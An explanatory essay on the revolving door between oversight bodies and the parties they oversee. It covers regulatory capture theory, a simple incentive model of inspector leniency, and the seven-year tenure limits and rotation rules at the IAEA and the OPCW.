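# Revolving doors between international technical bodies, governments and the industries they oversee

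## What the revolving door is and how it could sway an inspector

A revolving door is the movement of people, in either direction, between a body that oversees an activity and the parties it oversees. In 2008 Suzy Renckens left the European Food Safety Authority, the European Union's food risk agency, after five years running the unit that assesses genetically engineered plants. Two months later, according to FoodNavigator's *Case closed?*, she became a regional manager for biotechnology regulatory affairs at Syngenta, a company that makes and sells such plants. A German non-profit organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints against EU bodies, about how the agency had handled the move.

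Nothing in those facts shows that any plant got an easier assessment than it deserved. Such moves draw attention because the prospect of a job could bias an official's judgment before the move, and because of what the official then takes to the new employer. Nuclear inspectorates, health agencies, bank supervisors and the government bodies that now test AI models all hire from the fields they oversee and lose staff to them.

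A conflict of interest is a situation in which a private interest could affect an official judgment, or reasonably appear to, whether or not it does. A move through the revolving door does not by itself create such a conflict, and a conflict does not by itself amount to capture. The OECD's *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Sector*, written for its mostly wealthy member countries, distinguish an actual conflict from an apparent one, where outsiders suspect an influence that is not there, and from a potential one, which would arise only if the official took on certain duties. Once a private interest has distorted the official's work, the OECD calls it misconduct or abuse of office instead. The guidelines also note that an official who negotiates future employment while still in post is widely regarded as already having a conflict.

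An agency is captured when its decisions persistently favour the parties it oversees over its mandate. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because such a commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. The political scientists Samuel Huntington, in 1952, and Marver Bernstein, in 1955, drew on that letter in the first academic accounts of capture. Stigler set out the economic version in 1971 in *The theory of economic regulation*, arguing that as a rule an industry acquires its regulation and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Carrigan and Coglianese point out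 in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in his article.

Capture is much easier to allege than to prove. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) ask anyone who alleges it to say what the public interest required and to show that policy moved away from it, that the industry intended this shift, and that the industry did enough to have plausibly caused it. By that standard, Olney's letter shows only that one interested observer made a prediction. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement, from weak capture, where outside influence does some damage but the regulation is still worth having. They suspect that some weak capture is fairly common.

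### Who moves, and in which direction

Most rules deal with officials who leave an agency for the industry. Moving from industry into an agency raises a different worry, because the official's conflict of interest comes from a past job. *Regulating the Revolving Door* (2010), by the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, describes a case of movement in both directions: in 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration had a former lawyer for the agricultural company Monsanto draft its policy on agricultural biotechnology, and some years later the same person became a Monsanto vice-president.

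People also move between governments and agencies. A national official may join an international body for a few years and then return to the same ministry, regulator or state laboratory. Others hold two roles at once, such as outside experts, who are scientists advising an agency part-time while keeping a main job elsewhere, and employees on secondment, whom a company lends to a government office but continues to employ. Their private interest is a salary they currently earn, rather than a job they hope to get or used to have.

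A national bank regulator has one revolving door to watch, the one to the banks it oversees, because the government that employs it is not a bank. An international body has two, one to companies and one to states, and the door to states can matter more. States create the body, fund it and sit on its board, and in some fields it also inspects them. Nuclear safeguards, for example, are checks that nuclear material does not end up in weapons. They rest on agreements between the International Atomic Energy Agency and individual states, and inspectors check whether each state has kept its agreement. Many reactors and enrichment plants belong to states or state-owned companies, and a weapons programme is almost by definition run by a state. Yet the people who know how an enrichment plant works often learned it in a national programme, and many will want to return to one.

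European Union agencies have a milder version of the same arrangement. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman reported that national authorities appoint most members of these agencies' boards, and that the members represent their own states and remain under national ethics rules, which vary by country. Only a few of the boards the inquiry examined had any policy on what members do after their term.

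A state also has different rewards to offer. While a company has to create a new job and pay for it, a government can let an official's career resume or stall, and neither leaves much of a trace. Nearly all the theory on revolving doors concerns companies, but its logic could also apply to governments. Carpenter and Moss note that other interests, such as labour unions, could take the industry's place in their definition.

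### Four ways it could work

The best-known mechanism is leniency in the hope of a job. A company cannot lawfully promise a post in return for a soft report, and an official has no way to enforce such a promise. De Chiara and Schwarz (2021), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why the exchange could still work. If a company hires an inspector who let something pass, everyone still at the agency can see the hire and infer that the company rewards leniency. Inspectors can't learn this from a bribe, because it has to stay secret. The hire is also easy to defend in court, since the company can say that it wanted the person's skill. The company and the inspector never need to discuss the exchange, so investigators may have no evidence of it to find.

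The model's mechanism works only if the company deals with the agency repeatedly and cares enough about the future. Otherwise, the company's implied promise is not credible. Governments seem to meet these conditions rather well, since they expect to deal with the same inspectorate for decades.

Loyalty to a former employer can sway an inspector even without the prospect of a reward. Someone who spent fifteen years designing a type of plant may believe that it is safe, know the people who run it, and interpret an ambiguous measurement in their favour. Transparency International describes the risk as a pro-business bias in making and enforcing policy. This bias is harder to police than the hope of a job because the inspector may not notice it. An inspector who left on bad terms could instead be biased against the former employer.

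Confidential knowledge becomes a problem after an inspector leaves. A former inspector knows what the agency has found at a competitor's site, which cases are still open, and how inspectors choose what to look at. The new employer can profit from this even if the inspector's decisions were all correct. Such knowledge stays valuable for varying lengths of time, so Transparency International thinks a fixed waiting period suits it badly and would have the restriction last until the matter is finished or public.

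The remaining mechanism is access to former colleagues, and it affects officials who never changed jobs. When a former official calls, the people they used to work with are likely to answer. Research on American lobbyists gives some idea of what such contacts can be worth. According to Transparency International, lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost an average of 21 per cent of their revenue as soon as that senator left office. They presumably knew as much about the law as before, and lost the revenue because they had lost the connection.

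### The case for an open door

In many technical fields, the people able to inspect a thing are those who have built or operated it. An agency that refused to hire them would have to send inspectors who could not understand the answers to their questions. Movement from agencies to industry has benefits too. In *Conscientious regulation and post-regulatory employment restrictions*, a paper mostly about how to stop capture, Brezis and Weiss (1997) point out that regulators acquire knowledge that makes them more productive in the regulated industry than anywhere else. A former regulator on a company's staff is therefore no proof of corruption, and a total ban on such moves would waste that knowledge. De Chiara and Schwarz add that people will work for an agency at lower pay if they expect a well-paid job later. If such moves were banned, the agency would have to pay more or accept less able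 staff. Amit Seru, an economist who studies bank supervisors, told PBS that without the prospect of a later career in banking, the agencies would lose the pipeline of talent on which they depend.

A stronger claim is that the prospect of an industry job makes officials stricter. Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, gave two reasons. An official who studies the industry to become employable also becomes a better regulator. An official who wants companies to notice this competence may also regulate more aggressively, because a tough, well-informed examination demonstrates it. Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, argued that the revolving door can improve the performance of regulated firms. When managers and regulators serve fixed terms that end together, neither has much reason to honor commitments to the other, and firms invest little.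 Staggered terms and later jobs give both sides more reason to honor those commitments, because each could lose by breaking them.

This family of ideas is now called the schooling hypothesis. It holds that industry hires officials for their skill, so the prospect of a job rewards rigour instead of leniency. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) contrast "regulatory schooling" with the "quid pro quo" view, in which jobs repay favours. They thanked their editor for suggesting the schooling view, a sign that it was not widely known before then. They also warned that if companies pay for mastery of the rules, officials gain from rules that take years to master, which could lead to needless complexity. An inspector might likewise come to favour a test procedure that only a few insiders can run.

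### A small model of the disagreement

Arithmetic makes it easier to see what the two camps disagree about. Take an inspector who can write a strict report or a lenient one. Let qL be the chance of a job offer after lenient work and qS the chance after strict work. Let B be the value of the offer, counted as the extra it brings over the inspector's next-best career. Let c be the expected cost of leniency: the chance of discovery times the penalty, plus whatever a bad conscience weighs. Lenient work is then worth qL × B − c and strict work qS × B, so leniency pays if

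(qL − qS) × B > c.

In an invented example, qL is 0.12, qS is 0.10 and B is $2 million. Leniency then raises the expected value of future jobs by 0.02 × $2 million, or $40,000. If the inspector sees a 5 per cent chance of discovery and would lose $500,000 if caught, c is $25,000 and leniency pays, at least for someone untroubled by conscience. If the chance of discovery doubles, c rises to $50,000 and leniency no longer pays.

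If strict inspectors are more likely to receive offers, with qL at 0.08 and qS still at 0.10, the gain from leniency becomes a loss of $40,000, even before counting any penalty. The inspector is as free to move to industry as before and the offer is just as generous, but the inspector now has a financial reason to be thorough. This is the schooling hypothesis, and the two camps disagree largely about the sign of qL − qS.

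The number of people who leave for industry is therefore weak evidence of this problem by itself. If 60 per cent of a unit's inspectors get offers whatever they write, qL and qS are equal and this mechanism has no effect. A unit that hardly anyone leaves could still have a problem if the few who do leave are the lenient ones and their colleagues have noticed. The effect depends on how large the inspector believes the difference between qL and qS to be, and a single conspicuous hire can change that belief.

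A cooling-off period is a set time after leaving one role during which a person may not take a role on the other side, or may do so only with limits. It is meant to reduce B, but delay alone may not do so. The company could add interest to the salary, leaving the official just as well off at no greater cost to itself in present value. Brezis and Weiss noticed this and showed that a delay reduces B only if the offer may lapse in the meantime, for example because the company fails or changes its management or the official falls ill, or if the official discounts the future more heavily than the company does. Suppose that the offer has a 10 per cent chance of lapsing in each year of waiting. After two years B is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × $2 million, or $1.62 million, and the gain from leniency falls from $40,000 to $32,400, which is still more than c if c is $25,000. A five-year wait would reduce the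 gain to about $23,600, which is below c. The company can also respond by raising its offer, and about $2.47 million would undo the effect of the two-year wait. The waiting period therefore raises the price of influence, and it works when that price exceeds what leniency is worth to the company.

If the schooling hypothesis is right, the same rule weakens a good incentive. With the signs reversed, the two-year wait cuts the reward for strictness from $40,000 to $32,400. De Chiara and Schwarz propose barring only officials who failed to produce evidence against the company, which would remove the reward for leniency and keep most of the benefits of movement. It would also bar honest inspectors who found no evidence because there was none, and De Chiara and Schwarz concede that a company able to affect its own safety might invest too little in it so that it stays free to hire.

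### What each remedy acts on

The inequality covers only the hope of a job, not loyalties, confidential knowledge or access. A rule that deals well with one of these mechanisms may have no effect on the others.

A declaration of interests is a form on which an official or adviser lists jobs, income, research funding and investments that might create a conflict. It reveals past ties and current second roles, but the OECD says that declaring an interest does not resolve the conflict. Recusal means stepping out of a particular decision because of a conflict, so that a person does not handle a case involving a former employer or one they hope to work for. On his first day in office, President Obama ordered US government employees to stay out of matters directly related to their former employers or clients for two years. Recusal suits occasional conflicts, but when the same conflict keeps recurring,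 the OECD prefers to reassign the duties.

Cooling-off periods reduce the value of the industry job and, while they last, limit access and let confidential knowledge go out of date. When Transparency International compared them in 2010, the period was one year in Ireland and Poland and two years in Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. Brazil required only four months but paid the former official's salary throughout, which answers the objection that the rule deprives people of a living.

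A tenure limit, which caps the number of years a person may serve in an organisation, leaves less time for loyalties and contacts to form. But everyone under such a limit needs another job by a known date, so job offers matter more to them. Internal rotation moves staff between posts inside the organisation so that no company or state deals with the same inspector for long. This loosens attachments and makes it harder to reward one person for one file. A ban on ever working for the overseen party removes the prospect of a job there and much of the later access that would come with it. It does nothing about loyalties that a recruit brought in, and it brings the full loss of expertise that comes from stopping such moves. Brezis and Weiss show that better pay for staying in public service also makes outside offers less attractive, though taxpayers pay for it.

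Rules on later jobs depend on someone knowing where people went. According to the OECD's *Anti-Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026*, 75 per cent of member countries had cooling-off rules for public officials in 2025, up from 70 per cent in 2022. Only 14 per cent tracked whether former ministers moved into sectors they had regulated, and 17 per cent did so for top officials.

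## The IAEA's seven-year limit on professional staff

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna, expects most of its professional staff to leave within about seven years. It calls this policy "rotation", a word most UN organisations use for moves between posts. The agency gives other reasons for the limit, but it also seems to guard against capture, because few people under it can build a whole career on good relations with the states they inspect. A large share of the staff are exempt, including, in late 2011, more than half of the professionals in the department that runs the inspections.

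### What a safeguards inspector does

Before a visit, safeguards inspectors study the site's design information and earlier reports. According to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) review for Congress, at the plant they count containers of uranium or plutonium and take measurements, such as the weight of a cylinder and the enrichment of the uranium in it. They compare the results with the plant's records and the amounts the state has declared. They also take environmental samples, which can contain traces of undeclared material, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites.

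Inspectors have little room for favour when they measure a weight, but they rely more on judgment back at their desks, where they join groups that compare what the agency knows about a country with what that country has declared. An experienced inspector may become the officer for a country and help draft the conclusions about it. The most far-reaching is the "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, with no sign of undeclared material or activities. For 2022 the agency reached this conclusion for 74 of the 134 countries that had accepted the necessary agreements, and left the question open for the other 60. Officials from one member state told GAO they feared that IAEA staff could be subjective in assessing countries when planning how to inspect each one. If loyalties or career hopes ever swayed a result, it would probably be during this desk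 work, though the inspector's colleagues in the group would have to accept it.

The IAEA asked that inspectors starting in 2024 have a relevant degree and at least five years of experience, preferably in the nuclear field, and warned that they would travel about 100 days a year. In GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005), IAEA officials said that few countries had candidates who knew uranium enrichment or fuel reprocessing and met the other requirements. Fewer than one in ten applicants for inspector posts in 2004 counted as well qualified. At the time, the agency was trying to recruit directly from enrichment and reprocessing plants in five countries with large nuclear programmes.

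### Who must leave and who may stay

The limit goes back to the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, under which permanent staff "shall be kept to a minimum". In *Review of Management and Administration in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a report for the Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews management across the UN system, Zhang and Inomata (2012) explained how the agency applied that principle. A professional's normal tour then lasted five years, and the agency could exceptionally add up to two more. The IAEA's current recruitment page, *Professional staff*, offers an initial contract of three years and gives the maximum tour as "normally" seven years, a length allowed only as an exception in 2012.

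Some staff stay much longer than seven years. The Director General, who heads the agency, can grant a long-term appointment of five years and extend it repeatedly until the person retires. The staff rules allow this where essential functions need continuity or where there are other compelling reasons in the agency's interest. The factors in the decision are whether the post needs continuity, whether the person's conduct and performance are of the highest excellence, and whether their expertise will remain useful for as long as they are likely to serve.

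A joint advisory panel discusses candidates for long-term appointments twice a year and makes recommendations. According to Zhang and Inomata, the Director General approved about 20 to 25 appointments after each meeting. No written policy limited how many staff could hold one, but successive Directors General had kept to an informal ceiling of 40 per cent. The chemical weapons inspectorate allows no such exceptions for staff subject to its tenure limit.

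Thomas Shea, quoted on the Iran nuclear deal in GBH's *Nuke Inspectors Gear Up for Iran but Americans Unlikely to Be Included* (2015), was an IAEA inspector for more than two decades. A strict seven-year limit would not have allowed a career that long.

### The 2012 review

In October 2011, 39.5 per cent of the agency's professional staff held long-term contracts, almost exactly the informal ceiling. The limit applied least in Safeguards, which employs the inspectors and is where capture would matter most. Of its 419 professionals, 54 per cent had long-term contracts, compared with 29 per cent in management and the Director General's offices, and 18 per cent in the departments for nuclear energy, nuclear applications, safety and technical cooperation. These figures imply that Safeguards had about 225 of the agency's 350 or so long-term contracts.

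Few professional staff left because of the seven-year limit. About 9 per cent of professionals left in 2011: 5.1 per cent retired, 2.1 per cent reached the end of a contract and 1.5 per cent resigned. Zhang and Inomata put departures due to rotation at less than 3.6 per cent, or fewer than 34 people. That upper bound appears to combine expired contracts with all resignations. Expired contracts alone would come to about 20 people.

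A rough calculation suggests why the number was so small. If 60 per cent of the agency's 950 professionals were on ordinary contracts and each stayed exactly seven years, about 82 would reach the limit each year. The Director General was approving 40 to 50 long-term appointments a year. If most of these were first grants rather than renewals, only 32 to 42 people would have had to leave each year, which is close to the number who did. On these assumptions, at least half of those who reached the limit stayed.

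The agency's Secretariat had also calculated the cost of rotation by comparing two employees serving seven years each with one serving fourteen. The second recruitment added EUR 74,000 in costs but saved EUR 150,000, so rotation was EUR 76,000 cheaper, or a little over EUR 5,400 a year. However, IAEA officials told GAO in 2005 that new inspectors, technicians and engineers usually needed one to two years to become fully capable. Replacing an inspector after seven years means going through that period twice. An inspector's starting pay in the notice for 2024 was about $94,000 with the Vienna allowance. If a newcomer is half as productive as a veteran for one to two years, the lost work is worth roughly $47,000 to $94,000. That would eliminate most or all of the saving, unless the Secretariat's EUR 74,000 already covered this time.

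Zhang and Inomata listed other harms. The lack of job security may deter good candidates, and staff who can't find another job may suffer hardship. Temporary staff may feel less loyalty to the agency. The agency also loses some institutional memory with each departure. The reviewers heard of key people who had left without preparing the information their successors needed, which in some cases seriously disrupted the work and damaged the agency's reputation with its partners.

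But they also saw benefits. Turnover brings in a steady supply of people fresh from laboratories and nuclear plants, who keep the staff as technically qualified as the national experts they deal with. Staff who go home take their knowledge to national institutions. Vacancies also let the agency change its mix of skills, hire more women and more people from under-represented countries, and perhaps part with weak performers. The benefit for women is the easiest to believe. Women made up 24 per cent of professionals in 2011. By June 2025 their share was 51.3 per cent, according to the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025), though that count also included some temporary staff. In the two years before that, 148 of the 175 people appointed to regular professional posts were women.

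The IAEA justifies rotation on the grounds that new staff bring fresh knowledge and returning nationals take expertise home. It does not cite independence from the states under inspection as a benefit.

Most staff who answered the reviewers' survey opposed the policy or wanted it reformed, while most of the member states' representatives and IAEA officials whom the reviewers interviewed wanted to keep it. Both samples were partial, as only 37.2 per cent of staff replied to the survey and only a limited number of the 22 member states approached were available to talk. Still, the split makes sense, since staff lose their jobs under the policy and governments get trained people back.

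The reviewers accepted the limit but criticised how the agency made exceptions to it. In one case described to them, managers recommended two equally competent people, both of whom the agency needed. Because the share of long-term posts was in effect fixed, only one stayed, and nobody gave a convincing reason for the choice. Zhang and Inomata recommended that the Director General apply the criteria strictly and document each decision. They were concerned with fairness, but how these decisions are made also matters for inspectors' independence. An inspector in the fifth or sixth year of service depends on the goodwill of a few senior people, and a poorly explained decision makes it hard to tell whether an inspector was refused a long-term post for being difficult.

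### How far the limit still binds

In 2011 the IAEA Secretariat forecast that 550 of its 950 professionals (58 per cent) would leave within seven years. In June 2025 it forecast that only 360 of 1,136 (32 per cent) would leave over the same length of time. Of those 360, 277 would reach retirement age and 83, only about 7 per cent of the professional staff, were already on their final fixed-term contract.

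The forecast's figure of 83 is a minimum, so it does not show that the limit has almost stopped working. It leaves out people on a first or second contract who will reach the limit before 2032. If the agency still keeps long-term appointments near 40 per cent, close to 700 of its professionals are on ordinary contracts, and all of them would have to leave by 2032 or get an exemption.

Actual departures suggest that the limit, or the prospect of it, still has some effect. In the two years to June 2025, 249 professionals left, or roughly 11 per cent of the staff each year. The forecast implies about 40 retirements a year. If people retired at that rate before 2025, about 170 of the 249 left for other reasons. That is about 7 per cent of staff a year, twice the upper bound for rotation in 2011. Some of their contracts had run out, and others probably resigned, perhaps because they expected their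 time at the agency to end.

It seems most likely that the limit now removes a minority of staff each year and leads an unknown number of others to leave early, and that retirement is the only large outflow the agency can predict. In 2023 the member states' General Conference still asked the Director General to use rotation, along with retirements, to open posts to under-represented countries. However, 199 of the 1,335 regular professional posts were vacant in June 2025, partly because budget constraints had delayed recruitment.

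### Lost expertise

If the seven-year limit were reducing the inspectorate's expertise, GAO's 2005 review should have found signs of it. The review did warn of a "looming human capital crisis", as 38 of the 75 senior inspectors and top managers in Safeguards were due to retire within five years. They included several specialists in uranium enrichment, whom the agency needed at that time to look for secret programmes.

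US and IAEA officials blamed the agency's staffing problems on mandatory retirement, at 62 for most staff, along with slow hiring and pressure to cut support staff such as the technicians who install monitoring equipment. It took more than two years to fill one senior technician's post at the laboratory that analyses environmental samples. Former IAEA staff told GAO about a colleague who had to retire after 25 years at the agency, having headed a section in each of its three inspection divisions. Long-term appointments already let people this senior stay beyond the seven-year limit, so rotation mainly removed people in mid-career.

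A rule that forces people out can also change who pays them. In 2003 the IAEA asked the United States for an expert in environmental samples but would not employ him because he was already 62. The United States instead hired him and supplied him to the agency as a part-time consultant, which cost more.

### Where they go next

The best evidence on what people do after leaving the IAEA concerns Americans. In *Safeguards Workforce Repatriation, Retention and Utilization*, Gallucci and Poe (2015) studied safeguards staff who had returned to the United States. Both researchers worked at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, and the department's nuclear security arm commissioned the study. They interviewed eleven people by phone, then sent a survey to 35, of whom 20 replied. Only eight of the 20 had been ordinary salaried staff. The others had been junior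 officers or "cost-free experts", specialists whom a member state pays for.

None of the eleven interviewees had looked for work outside safeguards. National laboratories, some of which also design nuclear weapons, recruited returning staff. For its 2005 review, GAO spoke to former IAEA employees who were then working at Los Alamos, one of the weapons laboratories. People also move to the IAEA. Poe left to become a cost-free expert there before the Brookhaven survey was finished, so Gallucci had to complete it without her.

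The jobs at home often disappointed former staff. More than half of the survey's respondents spent less than one day a week on safeguards, and a quarter spent no time on them. Several interviewees described living from one funded project to the next. A former inspector joined a private company that makes verification technology, but it gave her an administrative job and treated her field experience as a novelty. Another respondent, who moved into information technology, found that private employers regarded his years in Vienna as an "exotic curiosity".

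These samples are small, but they are some evidence against the revolving-door worry that staff will be lenient towards industry in the hope of a job. Such leniency makes sense only if the job is worth having, and private industry had little to offer these Americans. Connections to the state were more valuable, because national laboratories did the hiring and the government decided which projects they could work on.

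An American inspector has little opportunity to be lenient towards the United States, though, because as a recognised nuclear-weapon state it accepts IAEA safeguards only at selected facilities. If the prospect of a government job influenced such an inspector at all, it might make them harsher on countries that Washington distrusts, so capture by a state need not mean leniency. An inspector returning to a state that has its own enrichment plant and is fully inspected by the agency would be tempted to be lenient towards it, and a survey of Americans can't measure how strong that temptation is. Neither the Joint Inspection Unit nor the Brookhaven researchers looked for inspections that an inspector's career plans had altered.

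### What the limit does for independence

Rotation weakens former inspectors' contacts inside the agency, because their old colleagues leave too. But like any tenure limit, it makes the next job, often one in their home country, matter more. The value of a job offer, B in the earlier inequality, is much larger for a forty-year-old with eighteen months left on a contract and no other prospects than for a colleague with a long-term appointment, who can stay. By this reasoning, the exemptions in Safeguards remove some of the pressure that the limit creates.

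Secondment further strengthens the tie to the home state. The IAEA's *Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (1975) allow the Director General to borrow staff from another employer and reimburse that employer for keeping up their pension and health insurance. A seconded official could therefore work in Vienna while building up a pension at home.

Another IAEA rule deals with bias more directly. The agency told applicants for the 2024 intake that inspectors move between divisions during their service, partly to keep them impartial. Inspectors belong to one of three operations divisions or to a separate office for Iran, so a move usually means working on different countries. The section head with 25 years' service had worked in all three divisions, which suggests that the agency can weaken inspectors' attachments to particular countries without losing experienced staff. However, rotation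 does not address an inspector's loyalty to a government they hope to work for again.

The way the agency pays inspectors gives them some independence too. According to GAO, their salaries come only from the regular budget, to which every member state must contribute. IAEA officials said this was because voluntary money might not arrive, but the rule also prevents any single government from paying for an inspector of its choice. The rule does not cover everyone who works alongside the inspectors. In 2022 voluntary contributions paid for 35 cost-free experts and 24 junior officers in the safeguards programme, whose work included analysing fuel cycles and evaluating data. Cost-free experts can stay for up to seven years, the same limit as for ordinary staff.

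States can also influence inspectors who are still in the job, because they can refuse to accept particular people. In 2015 Shea told an American audience that Iran accepted no inspectors from the United States. In June 2024 the agency's Board of Governors called on Iran to reverse its withdrawal of approval for several experienced inspectors (IAEA, 2025). Whatever Iran's motives, a state that turned away its most demanding inspectors would be penalizing strictness, and neither tenure limits nor cooling-off periods would prevent that.

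### Rules on later jobs

Under the 1975 text of the staff regulations, serving staff may not seek or accept instructions from any government, and they need the Director General's approval to accept gifts, honours or pay from one. The text has much less about later employment, and its article on duties contains no cooling-off period or list of employers to avoid. Former staff still may not pass on unpublished information they learned in their posts or use it for private advantage.

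In 2008 the agency added an ethics policy, which invokes the UN system's standards of conduct for international civil servants. Zhang and Inomata found that directors, more senior officials and designated staff in fields such as finance, procurement and law had to file a declaration of interests every year. Ordinary inspectors, who rank below director, were not among them. Three members of the human resources division gave ethics advice on top of their normal work, and Zhang and Inomata suggested the agency consider a separate ethics office. More recently, the IAEA has tightened the conflict-of-interest terms for its consultants, who numbered 280 in June 2025.

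The duty of confidentiality is therefore the main protection for confidential information once an inspector has gone home, and some jobs would make that duty harder to keep. Gallucci and Poe recommended that the US government build recruitment pipelines into other agencies, including the intelligence services, for returning staff who could not find enough safeguards work.

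## The chemical weapons inspectorate's stricter seven-year rule

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, also limits its professional staff to seven years, but unlike the head of the IAEA, its Director-General cannot keep people on until they retire. Only the member states can allow exceptions. They allowed some as soon as the limit took effect, and since 2014 they have let the OPCW rehire inspectors who had to leave because of it.

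### What the OPCW inspects

The OPCW oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and requires states to destroy any they have. Its inspectors check the destruction. By 2018 they had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, according to OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025). In 2025 they carried out 12 inspections of facilities in China that deal with chemical weapons Japan abandoned there, according to OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). Other teams investigate alleged chemical attacks. The organisation must also stay ready for a challenge inspection, which one member state can demand at a site in another.

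Inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants, because some ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses. Member states declare the plants that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors check the declarations. An OPCW inspector might therefore hope for a later job with a company as well as a government, and what the inspector learns at a plant could be worth money to its competitors.

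### A "non-career organisation"

The OPCW calls itself a "non-career organisation", meaning it gives nobody a permanent contract. Under its staff regulations (2018), a first contract normally lasts at most three years. Staff should not expect renewal, which depends on their performance and on whether the organisation still needs their particular skills. Each renewal is supposed to be harder to get than the last. Staff can serve at most seven years in total, but the Director-General can exempt locally recruited support staff and linguists.

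The ten most senior officials below the Director-General, including the heads of verification and of the inspectorate, have even shorter contracts, of three years followed by up to four one-year extensions. An official who runs inspections in states that may resent them can therefore face a decision on renewal every year from the third year on. Member states choose the Director-General, who serves four years and can serve four more.

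The regulations also allow only citizens of member states to work at the OPCW, and require the Director-General to dismiss anyone whose country leaves the organisation. This may rarely matter in practice, but a government could end the employment of all its nationals there by withdrawing.

### How the limit took effect

The member states adopted the seven-year limit in July 1999 but left its starting date for later. They settled how to apply it in the OPCW's 2003 decision on tenure. From that year on, an average of one-seventh of the staff subject to the limit was to leave each year. Until the start of 2009, the Director-General could still keep people beyond seven years to avoid damaging the organisation's finances or work. By then, no more than 10 per cent of the staff in post in July 1999 could remain, and by the end of 2009 nobody subject to the limit was to have served longer than seven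 years.

The gradual start made sense because many of the young organisation's first employees had arrived at about the same time, and a strict limit would have forced them out in quick succession.

The 2003 decision does not explain why states wanted the limit. *国際機構における職員任期政策と職員の身分保障問題*, a Japanese study of tenure limits and job security in international organisations, reports that people consider such limits an effective way to stop a bureaucracy from becoming bloated and rigid. It names the OPCW as one of the few organisations with one. States also have an interest in the vacancies. The Convention requires the OPCW to recruit from as many countries as it can, and while one person holds a post for thirty years, no other nationality can fill it. Later debates about the limit centred on this point. As at the IAEA, the stated reasons do not include independence from the inspected parties.

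At least one employee challenged the policy before the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff complaints against many international bodies. Fauth's *Semi-Annual Review* (2008), a lawyer's digest of the tribunal's rulings, lists the case as dismissed. The tribunal was willing to rule against the OPCW, which lost two other cases in the same session, one about its provident fund and one about discipline. The employee probably had little to argue because the contracts promised no renewal.

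If everyone stays the full seven years allowed and starting dates are evenly spread, the average staff member has served three and a half years, and only two in seven have served five years or more. IAEA officials thought a new inspector needed one to two years to become fully capable. If the same is true of chemical inspectors, between one-seventh and two-sevenths of them are not yet fully capable at any given time.

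### Extensions for destroying weapons

Member states did not keep the 2009 cut-off. They amended the clause that contained it in 2006 and replaced the clause in November 2011. The OPCW's 2011 decision let the Director-General keep staff past seven years until 29 April 2016, up to a total of ten years' service. The extensions were for verifying and inspecting the destruction of chemical weapons. The deadline for that destruction was 29 April 2012, but some of the work, including on the weapons Japan had abandoned, was going to continue after it. The OPCW still needed people who knew how to inspect a destruction plant, and a newcomer could spend much of a seven-year term on a task that was coming to an end.

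States called this a one-time measure that "does not set a precedent for the future". Three years later they approved a different exception.

### Rehiring former inspectors

In December 2014 the member states authorised the Director-General to rehire former OPCW inspectors. They renewed that permission in 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2024. An inspector can be rehired only once, for up to three years, and only if no other qualified candidate with relevant experience is available, including through promotion. States still describe the arrangement as "exceptional and interim", although it has existed for twelve years.

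The need became acute during the pandemic. There were few inspections from 2020 to 2022, and OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2022) explains that new inspectors therefore got too little practice for enough of them to earn promotion. Because the OPCW limits tenure to seven years, the delay in their training also used up part of their time in the job. Someone who joined at the start of 2020 had served three of the seven years by the end of 2022.

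Meanwhile, the inspectors who could have taught them were about to leave. In 2023, 35 inspectors, including 21 inspection team leaders, reached the end of their regular tenure, according to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). Most of the 35 would have started in about 2016, when the extensions for destruction work ran out and the last long-serving inspectors had to leave. Their replacements may therefore have reached the seven-year limit together. If so, the gap in 2023 was partly a result of those earlier extensions, and another may follow around 2030 unless the OPCW has spread out its recruitment.

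States also limit rehiring, though they eased the limit slightly in 2024. Until then, rehired people could make up at most 20 per cent of the inspectors at the OPCW. The limit is now 20 per cent of authorised inspector posts, including vacant ones. With 100 authorised posts and 80 inspectors, for example, the change would raise the limit from 16 rehired inspectors to 20. The limit no longer falls when inspectors leave, which is when the OPCW most needs former inspectors.

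The rehired inspectors are supposed to teach as well as inspect. One OPCW job notice, *Inspector (P-4) Rehire*, gives them specific duties in coaching and passing on knowledge, which go into their individual work plans. This is a sensible use of three years, but it is also a sign that the ordinary handover between inspectors was not enough.

### Longer service and second terms

Rehiring helped only the inspectorate, but the limit also covers nearly all other professional staff. Member states discussed a more general exception between 2020 and 2022, and again in autumn 2023 in five meetings led by the ambassadors of New Zealand and Panama. The OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy to the Twenty-Eighth Session* (2023) describes two proposals. One would let a few people stay longer, and the other would let former staff of any kind return after a substantial break.

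The vast majority of delegations supported modest changes, and the first proposal came close to consensus. The second failed because some delegations feared it would further disadvantage under-represented regions. Former staff come disproportionately from countries that already had posts, and they would have an advantage over new applicants wherever selection rewards OPCW experience.

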